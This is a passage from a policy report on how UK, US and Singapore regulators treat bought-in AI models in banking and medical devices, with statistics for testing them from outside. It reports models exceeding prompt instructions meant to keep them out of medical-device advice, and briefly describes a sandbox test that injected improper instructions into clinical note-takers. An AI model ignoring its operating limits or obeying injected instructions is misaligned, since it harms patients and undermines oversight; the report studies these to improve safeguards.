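On 20 and 22 October 2025, the PRA met chief risk officers from 21 firms to discuss how SS1/23 applies to AI, and presented its thoughts on specific topics. It published the slides in November (PRA, 2025), and the Bank of England describes them as observations on how firms were complying.

The Bank of England's February 2026 summary covers its three other roundtables, one each for UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. Several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, but firms have an interest in keeping the rules flexible and the summary names nobody, so their praise is weak evidence. Participants' doubts about validating a model by tracing how it works are more informative, because they were criticising their own methods. They also thought AI agents made it harder to rely on a person approving each step.

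Participants described risk teams whose caution delayed projects, but disagreed about whether the teams were too cautious. The caution came partly from a shortage of people who understood AI, and partly from wanting to be able to demonstrate full compliance, which is difficult when some of the expected evidence belongs to an outside developer. Some participants asked supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice.

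The FCA published such examples on 19 October 2026, after the House of Commons Treasury Committee had also demanded practical guidance. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes for firms. Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), list the publication's three areas as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. A media alert in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) summed up the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

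The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). A bank can rely too much on a provider in two ways that need different remedies. If it accepts the vendor's word that the letters are accurate, it should test them itself. If it couldn't answer its complaints without the vendor, testing won't fix that, and it should train more staff or find a second supplier.

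The examples don't bind firms, but they probably still matter. Before they came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray predicted that they would influence the questions supervisors ask, and recommended keeping a file of approvals, tests, supplier assessments and committee minutes. Latham & Watkins expect more scrutiny and advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, concluded that insurers need different controls for different uses.

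David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). Examples can help a firm see which questions to ask without settling how much evidence is enough, which is mostly what a manager facing personal liability wants to know. The FCA has at least been clear about who is responsible. Its November reminder about AI agents covered senior managers as well as the business (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)).

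### The United States and Singapore

In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced model risk guidance from 2011 on 17 April 2026. The new version, set out in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still applies to other kinds of AI model, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out.

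An American bank would therefore find guidance there on validating an ordinary credit-scoring model but not on validating the complaints assistant, which is harder to check. Even without the exclusion, the assistant might not count as a model, because the American definition covers methods that produce "quantitative estimates". That could include a suggested refund but not the letter containing it. The British definition covers both.

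The American guidance is also weaker. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to KPMG (2026), they will do so only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Consumer law and guidance on managing suppliers still apply to an American bank's assistant. But the bank's validators have no official standard to hold the vendor to, and a contributor to American Banker complained that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many AI problems for themselves.

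The regulators have a reason for waiting, since detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months could be out of date before banks had finished applying them. But banks are buying generative and agentic AI products in the meantime. The regulators promised to request information about banks' use of these products, but that request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

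By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises both banks and insurers, proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025. The guidelines explicitly cover generative AI and agents, and would have firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Rating reliance would help with the complaints assistant, because it would distinguish a bank whose staff read every complaint from one whose staff approve the assistant's output without checking it.

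A review of banks' practices that the authority had published a year earlier found that some banks were making up for what AI suppliers wouldn't tell them by running their own extra tests, planning for the supplier's failure and negotiating better contract terms. Singapore's proposal takes much the same approach as Britain's SS1/23, but it also applies directly to insurers and small firms, which SS1/23 leaves out.

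### Accountability without control

Many firms think it is unfair to be held responsible for a model they can't see or change. The industry group TheCityUK told the Mills Review that its members wanted more clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime apply when unregulated technology companies are in the supply chain. In a joint post from June 2025, cited by Ropes & Gray, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office reported that some firms had held back from using outside AI tools because they were unsure who was responsible for them.

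That evidence is hard to interpret. The rules did harm if the firms held back tools that would have helped customers, but worked as intended if the firms held back tools they couldn't explain or check.

The bank can be held responsible because it chose the product and because it could have prevented most of the harm without seeing the model's weights. It could have kept letters about debt away from the assistant, asked what happens when the model declines to answer, or counted the holding replies.

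The argument is less convincing when a bank can't realistically decline the model, because the vendor added it mid-contract or every competing product runs on one of the same few models. The bank can still switch the feature off if the vendor allows it.

Small firms have the least bargaining power, and checking a product takes them as much work as it takes large ones. A credit union needs as long as a large bank to mark 740 complaints, and one that gets 300 complaints a year doesn't have that many recent ones to mark. It sends only about six replies a week, though, so a manager can read every complaint and reply. The assistant then saves less time, but the credit union can use it responsibly without a validation team.

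That solution doesn't work for high-volume uses. If the same credit union bought a model to screen 50,000 payments a month for fraud, its staff couldn't review them all, and it would have too few confirmed frauds to test the model properly. If it didn't buy the model, its members might lose more money to fraud than they would with an imperfect one.

Shared validation might help small firms. SS1/23 already lets a subsidiary rely on its parent company's validation of a model the parent built, if the parent meets the PRA's standards, the data and assumptions suit the subsidiary, and the checks are rigorous enough for the subsidiary's risks. Regulators could accept a similar arrangement for small firms. For example, a trade body could test one fraud product for fifty credit unions using their pooled cases, and each credit union would then check that its own members and payments resembled those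 in the test.

A bank can owe a customer redress without deserving a fine. A customer who received a holding reply when they needed help should get redress from the bank whether or not the bank could have known about the fault, because the customer had even less control than the bank. A fine should depend on what the bank could reasonably have found out and done. The Senior Managers regime already applies a similar test to individuals, giving a manager who took reasonable steps a defence even if the model failed.

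The bank can then try to recover the cost of redress from its vendor, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a credit union that pays £3,000 a year for its assistant could owe its members several times that amount and recover only £3,000.

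## Assessing medical products built on someone else's model

Financial regulators mostly ask whether a bank is using a model responsibly, while medical regulators first ask whether a company may sell a product for a stated use at all. The company that sells a medical device under its own name is legally its manufacturer and is responsible for every component, including the ones it bought. If a vendor builds a device on a general-purpose model, the model is a component, like the battery in an infusion pump.

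A model's developer can't easily give a device maker a specification that stays accurate for years, as a battery supplier can. Henrietta Hughes (2025), England's patient safety commissioner, points out in *We need to ensure that AI in healthcare is safe* that the device rules largely predate AI and suit stable products with defined uses.

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals a note-taking product that records a consultation, turns the speech into text, and uses a general-purpose model to draft a clinical note and a letter to the patient's GP. The NHS calls such products ambient voice technology. The vendor is planning an upgrade that would suggest likely diagnoses and rate how urgently the patient needs treatment.

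### Deciding what the product is for

The vendor first has to define the intended purpose of each version. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) gives nine examples. A product isn't a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters, or suggests codes for conditions that someone has named, and a clinician checks the result. It becomes a device if the manufacturer intends it to suggest diagnoses or to order tests without anyone's approval. Device law therefore doesn't cover the vendor's basic note-taker, but it does cover an upgrade intended to do either of these things.

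Two of the nine examples describe the same software, which summarises consultations. Only the second counts as a medical device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A vendor can't escape regulation by writing "not for diagnosis" if its website or sales presentations imply a medical use.

The vendor can't give an assurance at this stage that the model will stay within its intended purpose, because the developer trained it to do much more than write notes. The MHRA accepts that such products will sometimes produce unintended outputs. It says these don't by themselves create a new intended purpose, but it expects manufacturers to design against them.

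In the AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for medical AI, the British company TORTUS measured how often its own note-taker went wrong. It described the work in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The company ran 580 real consultations through the product in the background, with two safety mechanisms switched on and off. One, called the Shell, compares the draft note with the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The other, the Context Guardrail, checks any extra text typed by the clinician for instructions the product shouldn't follow. A separate model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether any remaining unsupported statement could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. TORTUS also ran simulated consultations to which it had added improper instructions.

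| Mechanisms switched on | Simulated notes with a risky unsupported statement | Real notes with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The 39% counts every note with at least one bad statement, though on average only about 3% of the pieces of text in a note were bad. In a simulated consultation, the judge flagged a standard line advising the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, because nobody had said it. That line made the record false, but it did not diagnose anything. The figure measures errors that might matter, which is a broader category than errors that would turn a note-taker into a diagnostic tool. Even so, at the 20% rate, a hospital producing 5,000 notes a week would have 1,000 with at least one such statement and would depend on its clinicians to catch them.

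### Who checks the risk class

If the product is a device, its risk class determines whether anyone outside the company examines it before sale. In Great Britain, the manufacturer of a Class I device declares its own product compliant and registers it with the MHRA. Devices in Class IIa or above need a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA authorises. Software that supplies a diagnosis or "decisive information" for one belongs in at least Class IIa, so the vendor's upgrade would need a certificate.

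TORTUS sells its note-taker as a self-certified Class I device, although under the July guidance a product like it might not be a device. NHS England built a tool for summarising hospital notes, which it also tested in the Airlock, and intends to self-certify it too. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), members of the expert committee observed that nobody verifies a Class I manufacturer's statement of intended purpose when the device goes on the market. They suggested publishing the statements so that hospitals could at least compare them.

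A vendor can work out its product's risk class without any information from the model's developer. This is a weakness of the system, because the class depends on what the vendor intends the product to do, not on what the underlying model can do.

### The technical file and bought-in software

The technical file holds the manufacturer's evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed. Manufacturers usually compile the file by following international standards, including ISO 14971 on managing risk and IEC 62304 on developing software. IEC 62304 classes bought-in software as "software of unknown provenance" if the manufacturer can't vouch for how it was developed. For such software, the manufacturer sets out what it needs the component to do, reviews the supplier's published list of known faults, and plans for what happens if the component fails.

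Assessing a third-party component by its version number and known bugs works well for a database, which has a list of bugs being fixed. A general-purpose model has no comparable list. It may tend to invent a drug allergy occasionally, for example, and the model's developer may not know how often this happens in clinic notes. The medical product's vendor also can't describe the model's training data, and may never hear about faults reported by the developer's other customers.

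NHS England, the manufacturer of a summarising tool built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested the effect of replacing that model with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first compared how Anthropic had designed and trained the two models, and rated each difference by how much it might change the summaries. It rated the difference in architecture as low because it understood the improvements to be aimed at coding, long-range planning and operating computers. That is plausible, but NHS England couldn't examine either architecture to check.

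NHS England then ran both models on synthetic patient notes. The newer model's summaries were more complete and more concise but less readable, and NHS England learned more from this test than from the paper comparison. The paper comparison did show that the newer model refuses fewer requests, so NHS England recommended extra tests on notes that mention self-harm or overdoses. The bank with the complaints assistant could have used the same test.

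The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a subtler problem, which workshop participants called a regulatory blind spot. A vendor may restrict its product to approved medical sources, but the model may still answer from its general training when those sources don't cover the question. When the answer is correct, nobody notices that it came from a part of the model the manufacturer never validated.

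### Clinical evidence and false outputs

The manufacturer then has to show that the product works for its stated use. AutoMedica, one of four companies to complete the Airlock's pilot, tested SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from official British guidelines and cites the passages it used. According to MHRA figures, SmartGuideline made no major false statements in 333 tests, compared with 6 in 80 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model answering without those safeguards. But in 35 cases SmartGuideline reported that it lacked the information to answer when the guidelines contained it, which GPT-4o never did. These errors matter because a doctor who is told there is no relevant guidance may reasonably stop looking.

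AutoMedica worked on the omissions and tested again. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), SmartGuideline produced no false outputs on 436 questions, while the baseline model produced 23. SmartGuideline's true rate of false outputs could still plausibly be as high as about 0.7%, but the method is promising because a vendor can tie a model to approved sources without help from the model's developer. The MHRA team recommended that official guidance encourage it.

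Tests in controlled conditions can also measure the wrong thing. TORTUS's Context Guardrail clearly reduced bad statements in the simulated consultations but had no statistically significant effect in the real ones, because real doctors weren't trying to trick the software. Another weakness is that 473 of the 493 simulated consultations came from public datasets, and only the developer of the underlying model could rule out having trained on them.

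TORTUS used an AI judge to mark answers because no other method could handle thousands of consultations in the time available. Philips, in the pilot, used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports and explored ways of assessing them. The MHRA concluded that when one language model judges another, it may reinforce the other's errors instead of catching them. NHS England's work suggested the same, and the MHRA now regards an AI judge as insufficient on its own.

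### What counts as an explanation

The 2002 regulations don't mention explainability, so the Airlock examined what different people need explained. Regulators may need to know how the developer built the model, what features it uses and what its limits are. A clinician looking at one result needs to know why the software produced it and when to overrule it. Patients may mainly want to know that AI was involved and what safeguards exist.

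A vendor using someone else's model can't give the regulator all the information it needs, because the model's developer holds most of it, but the vendor can better meet the clinician's needs. Panakeia, whose product analyses slides of bowel cancer tissue, linked its results to measurements of the tissue and tumour, which a person can check more easily than a coloured heatmap. Note-taking software could link each sentence of a note to the words in the transcript that support it. The doctor could then check whether the patient reported chest pain, but couldn't tell why the model left out dizziness the patient also mentioned.

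### After the product goes on sale

Post-market surveillance rules that took effect in June 2025 require manufacturers to keep collecting evidence about devices in use and to report serious incidents. The MHRA found that manufacturers and users underuse the existing reporting systems, and that people often discover problems such as over-reliance only after harm has occurred, if at all.

Incident reporting works for obvious failures, such as a pump that stops, but it is slow to detect a clinical note that omits a symptom, because the omission causes no incident until another doctor relies on the note, perhaps months later. Newton's Tree tried continuous monitoring in the pilot and reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals. At one hospital, it found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and inexperience had contributed. A manufacturer that waited for complaints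 would probably have missed this pattern.

Protecting patients' privacy makes monitoring harder. TORTUS doesn't routinely store consultations, and when its system flags a poor note, the company keeps the data for at most 14 days. Nobody can reread a year's notes to find a slow change, so the company has to detect it from its statistics. If the model caused the change, its developer may already know about it from another customer, but device law doesn't require the developer to tell TORTUS.

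The Airlock's evidence comes from few companies. Seven products took part in the second phase, out of 51 applications, and only three went beyond workshop discussion to virtual or real-world testing. The companies ran those tests and wrote up the results themselves. Companies that volunteer for a regulator's scrutiny are also unlikely to be careless.

### The NHS's rules for note-takers

The NHS changed its position on note-taking tools within about fifteen months. According to PharmiWeb, NHS England's April 2025 guidance counted tools as medical devices if they summarised as well as transcribed. Suppliers needed Class I registration to join the NHS's registry of self-certified products. Under the July 2026 guidance, products intended only for summarising and similar clerical work fall outside device law.

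The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said the aim was to remove ambiguity and speed up the use of lower-risk tools (Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*). The industry body techUK welcomed the clarity (*Ambient voice technology regulation*). Some ambiguity remains about the registry, which is still open. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, which discusses the July guidance, says suppliers will generally need device registration to be listed on it, but it is hard to see how a supplier can register a product as a device when the regulator says it isn't one.

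In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that these tools do more than clerical work, because summarising involves judging what matters. It expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* also object that doctors will have to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess.

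The college is right that summarising involves clinical judgement. If a patient mentions chest pain, a new pet and a holiday in Spain, the software has to select which to leave out. But the old arrangement protected patients less than the college suggests, because manufacturers checked their own work under Class I registration.

For products outside device law, the hospital is now in much the same position as the bank. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent with the MHRA on the day of the guidance, hospital boards learn what they should assure themselves of:

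- clinicians review and approve anything the software writes before relying on it for care
- staff know that the output may be wrong, and how to report an incident
- somebody checks whether a new feature has turned the product into a device
- the contract lets the hospital monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model

The contract terms are the most useful item for a hospital that can't inspect the model, provided it asks for them before signing. The first item is weaker than it looks because it depends on people checking the product's output. Participants in the Airlock's workshops warned that people check less carefully as they come to trust a product, and TORTUS's product is accurate enough to earn that trust. With both mechanisms on, the transcript or the clinician's own text supported almost 99% of the pieces of text in its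 real notes. Doctors who rarely find errors will probably read later notes less closely, so the MHRA suggests that manufacturers also monitor the reviewers, for example by measuring how long they spend on a note and how much they change.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Of 761 responses to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to want change, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion in general.

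The Commission reported on 10 September 2026. Its best-known proposal is staged authorisation, in which hospitals would first use a new product under close supervision and tight limits, and the manufacturer would earn fuller authorisation by showing that the product works. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) also lists continuous monitoring, a way for the public to look up safety information about particular devices, and stronger enforcement powers.

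HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission found self-declaration for Class I devices leaves regulators with a limited understanding of many products' risks, and that some products may need more oversight before use. The Commission also wants a clearer definition of a medical device, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and contracts that spell out what the manufacturer and the hospital will each do. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the MHRA's decision six weeks earlier to leave many note-takers outside device law, where staged authorisation wouldn't apply to them.

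The recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also do not extend to the model's developer. The shared-responsibility model that HTN describes covers manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and their partners, but not a company that only supplies the underlying AI model. The Commission cannot change the law, and its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) leaves it to the government to say separately which proposals it will take forward.

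### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

A vendor that adds diagnoses to its note-taking software needs a certificate, but a patient can type the same symptoms into a general chatbot and get a diagnosis. No medical regulator has assessed the chatbot, because its developer sells it for general use and says that it isn't for medical use.

American law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from device regulation. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter instructed GPT-4 and Llama 3 to stay within this exemption, then asked them about preventive care and emergencies. Both models readily gave advice of the kind that would make a product a device, so an instruction in a prompt was evidently a poor way to keep a model within a legal category.

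Those models are old now, and a product built on a later one outscored doctors in the test by Hicks and colleagues. But more accurate diagnosis makes a chatbot, if anything, more like a medical device. Developers have also dropped many of the warnings. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers in 2022 and in under 1% in 2025. A disclaimer remains in the terms of use, where few patients will read it.

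A model that performs well alone may still not help the people using it, so a regulator that tests only the model could miss the problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what was wrong and what they would do. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever methods they normally would. The models, including GPT-4o, were older ones, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for details that a worried person leaves out.

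The MHRA's rule on disclaimers might apply to some chatbots. If a company says its product isn't for diagnosis but advertises that its models outperform doctors on medical questions, the advertising could count as an implied medical claim. However, the July guidance covers only note-takers, and the MHRA would have to argue the point against a well-funded company.

### The United States

The FDA also regulates devices by their intended use. A 2016 law removed some decision-support software from the agency's oversight, provided the software advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. The review condition is hard to apply to products built on language models, because the explanations a model generates are unreliable.

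In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption. Previously, it treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it won't enforce the rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions. An American vendor could therefore sell doctors some tools that would need a certificate in Britain. When it issued the guidance, the FDA hadn't treated general chatbots such as ChatGPT as devices, even though patients use them and the exemption doesn't cover software for patients.

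The FDA has twice asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI. In November 2024 the committee spent two days discussing what evidence the FDA should seek over a product's life, including when the manufacturer has limited information about the model it bought. In November 2025 it discussed mental health. The FDA described a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, then progressively riskier versions, such as one sold without a prescription or one that makes the diagnosis. At that point the FDA had authorised no generative AI device for mental health, but many people were already discussing their depression with general chatbots. The committee only advises the FDA, and neither meeting produced binding rules.

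### Where to draw the line

Regulators could treat a general chatbot as a medical device once people use it for health. A wrong answer is just as dangerous to patients whatever the developer intended, and the developer knows from its own traffic that people ask medical questions. But device law requires a defined use to test against, and a general chatbot has thousands. A developer that had to provide evidence for so many uses would probably make its model refuse medical questions, which would hurt people who can't get an appointment. Anyone could still download an open-weight model that answers such questions.

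The present system roughly amounts to regulating only products that make medical claims. It is cheap to run, and vendors can usually work out whether the rules apply to them. But it rewards companies for not saying what their products do, and the Royal College of Physicians objects that regulators may treat similar tools differently because of their marketing. The MHRA can answer that it considers how a manufacturer designs and presents the whole product, and its examples support this. Even so, that approach doesn't help with a chatbot whose maker carefully avoids medical claims.

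An Airlock workshop on a weight-loss service run by the company Numan suggests where a regulator could draw the line. Participants were comfortable treating general advice on diet and exercise as wellness support, but not explanations of a particular patient's blood results, especially if the software also remembered earlier ones. A regulator could therefore leave the general chatbot alone and treat any feature that takes in and interprets a person's medical records as a medical device, regardless of the disclaimer. Some people would still paste their results into the general chatbot, but the rule would cover features that companies build to interpret them.

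The third proposal is to license medical AI on evidence of competence, as states license doctors. Bressman, Shachar and colleagues raise the idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), and the Commission's L-plates are a cautious version of it. Utah began something similar in January 2026, when it let a company called Doctronic renew some routine prescriptions by AI, with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each class of medicine. This approach suits products with a wide range of uses, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's weights.

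A medical exam works for doctors partly because they have also spent years treating patients under supervision, and because one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. Bean and colleagues found that a model can pass the exam and still fail a patient who describes the symptoms badly. Every hospital using that model will get the same mistake. A regulator would also have to license a particular version of a particular product, and test it again when the model or the software around it changed. The regulator could do this without the developer's cooperation if its tests were good enough.

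## Testing a model from the outside

Black-box access is often enough to measure how frequently a product fails at a particular job. The bank can test its complaints assistant without asking the developer for anything, and the FCA can ask for the results or have a skilled person repeat the test. The vendor's prompt and filters don't make the measurement less valid, because customers receive letters from the whole product, not the model alone.

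### Choosing a harm and finding cases

The bank first has to define a harm precisely enough that two people reading the same letter would agree on whether it had occurred. "Poor reply" is too vague, but "the letter gives the wrong deadline for going to the ombudsman" can be tested, because customers normally have six months from the bank's final response. "A customer who mentions suicide gets a holding reply" can also be tested.

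The bank should also decide in advance how many failures it will accept, because a team that has already seen a 2% failure rate can usually find reasons to accept it. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, audited three AI systems that decide what a company should offer people who complain about financial products. Priest fixed the main hypotheses and the analysis beforehand, then ran the analysis once on 1,000 complaints not used in the earlier work.

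The cases should come from the bank's own files, with spelling mistakes left in. The bank should also report results separately for rare groups, such as the one customer in 400 who mentions suicide, because if the assistant failed every one of those customers, its failure rate across all letters would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Invented letters can fill gaps, for example if no customer has yet complained in Welsh. But people who write test cases tend to write more clearly than angry customers and are more likely to keep to one subject.

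### Fixing the product and repeating the runs

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so the bank records the model version, system prompt, policy documents, filters, settings and date. It should send the test letters through the account it uses for real letters, because a vendor's demonstration account may run a newer model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends a separate audit for each configuration that a hospital deploys. Detecting later changes to a configuration requires separate checks.

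Details of a test that look trivial can affect its result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rank groups of four candidates and found that the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place. This effect was at least as large as any effect of race they measured on the same rankings. A firm that uses a model to rank applications should therefore shuffle their order when testing the model, and probably in regular use too.

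The same letter can also produce different drafts on different days. Setting a model's randomness to zero reduces this variation but doesn't reliably remove it. If the assistant sends a holding reply to a certain letter one time in five, a tester who runs the letter once has a four-in-five chance of missing the fault. Running it ten times reduces that chance to about one in nine.

Small changes in wording have a similar effect. Priest had two models rewrite American complaints in 36 styles suggesting writers of different ages, places, education and social class, and told them to keep every fact. Depending on the system, 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs of versions of the same complaint got different decisions on whether to pay money. At a bank with 4,000 complaints a month, roughly 100 to 250 customers a month would have got a different decision on payment if they had worded their complaint differently.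 Two of the systems, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, are small models and no longer new, so a current product may be more consistent. A bank can check this by rewriting a few hundred of its own complaints and comparing the decisions.

Repeated runs don't replace new cases. If the bank runs 240 letters ten times each, the 2,400 drafts provide much less evidence than 2,400 separate letters would, because a letter that goes well once will usually go well again. With *n* letters, *m* runs of each and a correlation *r* between runs on the same letter, the drafts are worth about *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) separate letters. If *r* is 0.5, the 2,400 drafts are worth about 436 letters, and if runs on the same letter always agree (*r* = 1), they are worth 240.

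### Checking the graders

When complaint handlers mark the draft letters blind, two of them should mark some of the same letters, since frequent disagreement means the definition of the harm needs revising. AI graders are much faster, but the MHRA doesn't regard them as sufficient on their own.

To check a grader, human or AI, a tester can give it letters with known faults. Priest did this when checking whether rewritten complaints had kept their facts. Two AI models compared the rewrites with the originals, and Priest slipped in 100 deliberately altered texts, planning to rely on a checker only if it caught at least 80 of them. The results still depended heavily on the checker, with one flagging important factual changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%.

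False alarms cause more trouble when real faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts contain a wrong deadline, and a grader catches 80% of bad drafts but wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It will flag about 28 drafts, of which only 8 are bad, so the assistant will appear to produce nearly three times as many bad drafts as it does. A person should therefore read everything the grader flags, and also a random sample of what it passes to estimate how many faults it missed.

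### The rule of three

Even if the test finds no failures, the true failure rate could be above zero. A short calculation gives an upper limit for it.

If the assistant fails at a rate *p*, the chance that one letter goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent letters all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean result:

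(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is why the vendor's 500 clean drafts gave a limit of 0.6%.

| Clean, independent letters | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would allow in a year's 48,000 letters |
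| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 4,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 480 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 48 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Fewer than 1 |

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a bank therefore needs to test about 3,000 letters without finding a failure. It should plan to test more, because even a good product will probably fail at least once in that many. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the target, 3,000 letters will contain at least one failure 78% of the time. One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*, so the bank would need 4,700 or 6,300 letters to support the same claim. It has to decide before it starts when it will add more letters, because otherwise it could keep adding them until the result met the target.

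The rule makes it hard to establish low failure rates for rare groups. The bank's 240 letters that mention suicide can show at most that the failure rate for those customers is below about 1.25%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 such letters. The bank receives about 120 a year, so it would need 25 years of files, but thirty banks of the same size would collect 3,000 in ten months. A regulator could organise that pooling. Because the letters contain some of the most private things people tell a bank, each bank would have to run its own letters through its own assistant and share only the marks.

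Finding a common fault takes far fewer cases than proving that a fault is rare. If the developer's tighter safeguard affected even one in ten letters about suicide, a test of 30 such letters, which the bank could run every week, would have a 96% chance of catching it.

### An advertised rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' hospital records. On 18 September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company over its claims about accuracy, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Troutman (2024) notes that it also advertised a "critical" rate of less than 0.001%, an equivalent figure.

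Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Texas thought Pieces' severe hallucination rate was "likely inaccurate". The settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its measures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately.

Showing an error rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free summaries, by the rule of three. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used Pieces' product, which had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. The main expense would be labor, since reading 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about fifteen people working for a year.

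An automatic grader would be cheaper but would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one sound summary in 1,000, people would have to investigate 300 false alarms. If it missed half of the severe errors, Pieces would need to grade twice as many summaries to support the same claim.

The figure also depends on what the company counts as "severe". A company that counts only errors likely to injure a patient will report a much lower rate than one that counts every invented symptom. Requiring Pieces to explain its measures was therefore useful even without a finding about the true rate. A hospital that sees a claim like this could ask, without a statistician's help, how many summaries the company checked, who checked them and what they counted.

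### Testing for unequal treatment

Fairness tests need more cases than people expect. Suppose a lender's model recommends approving 70% of applicants in one group, and the regulator wants to know whether the rate for another group is as low as 65%. Chance alone will produce some gap between two samples. The tester therefore picks two standards: no more than a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists, and an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a gap of this size if it does. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and the number of cases needed in each group is:

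(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of applicants needed. Detecting a difference between rates of 70% and 69% would take about 33,000 applicants per group. If a lender compares 200 people in each group and finds no significant difference, that is only weak evidence that there is no gap.

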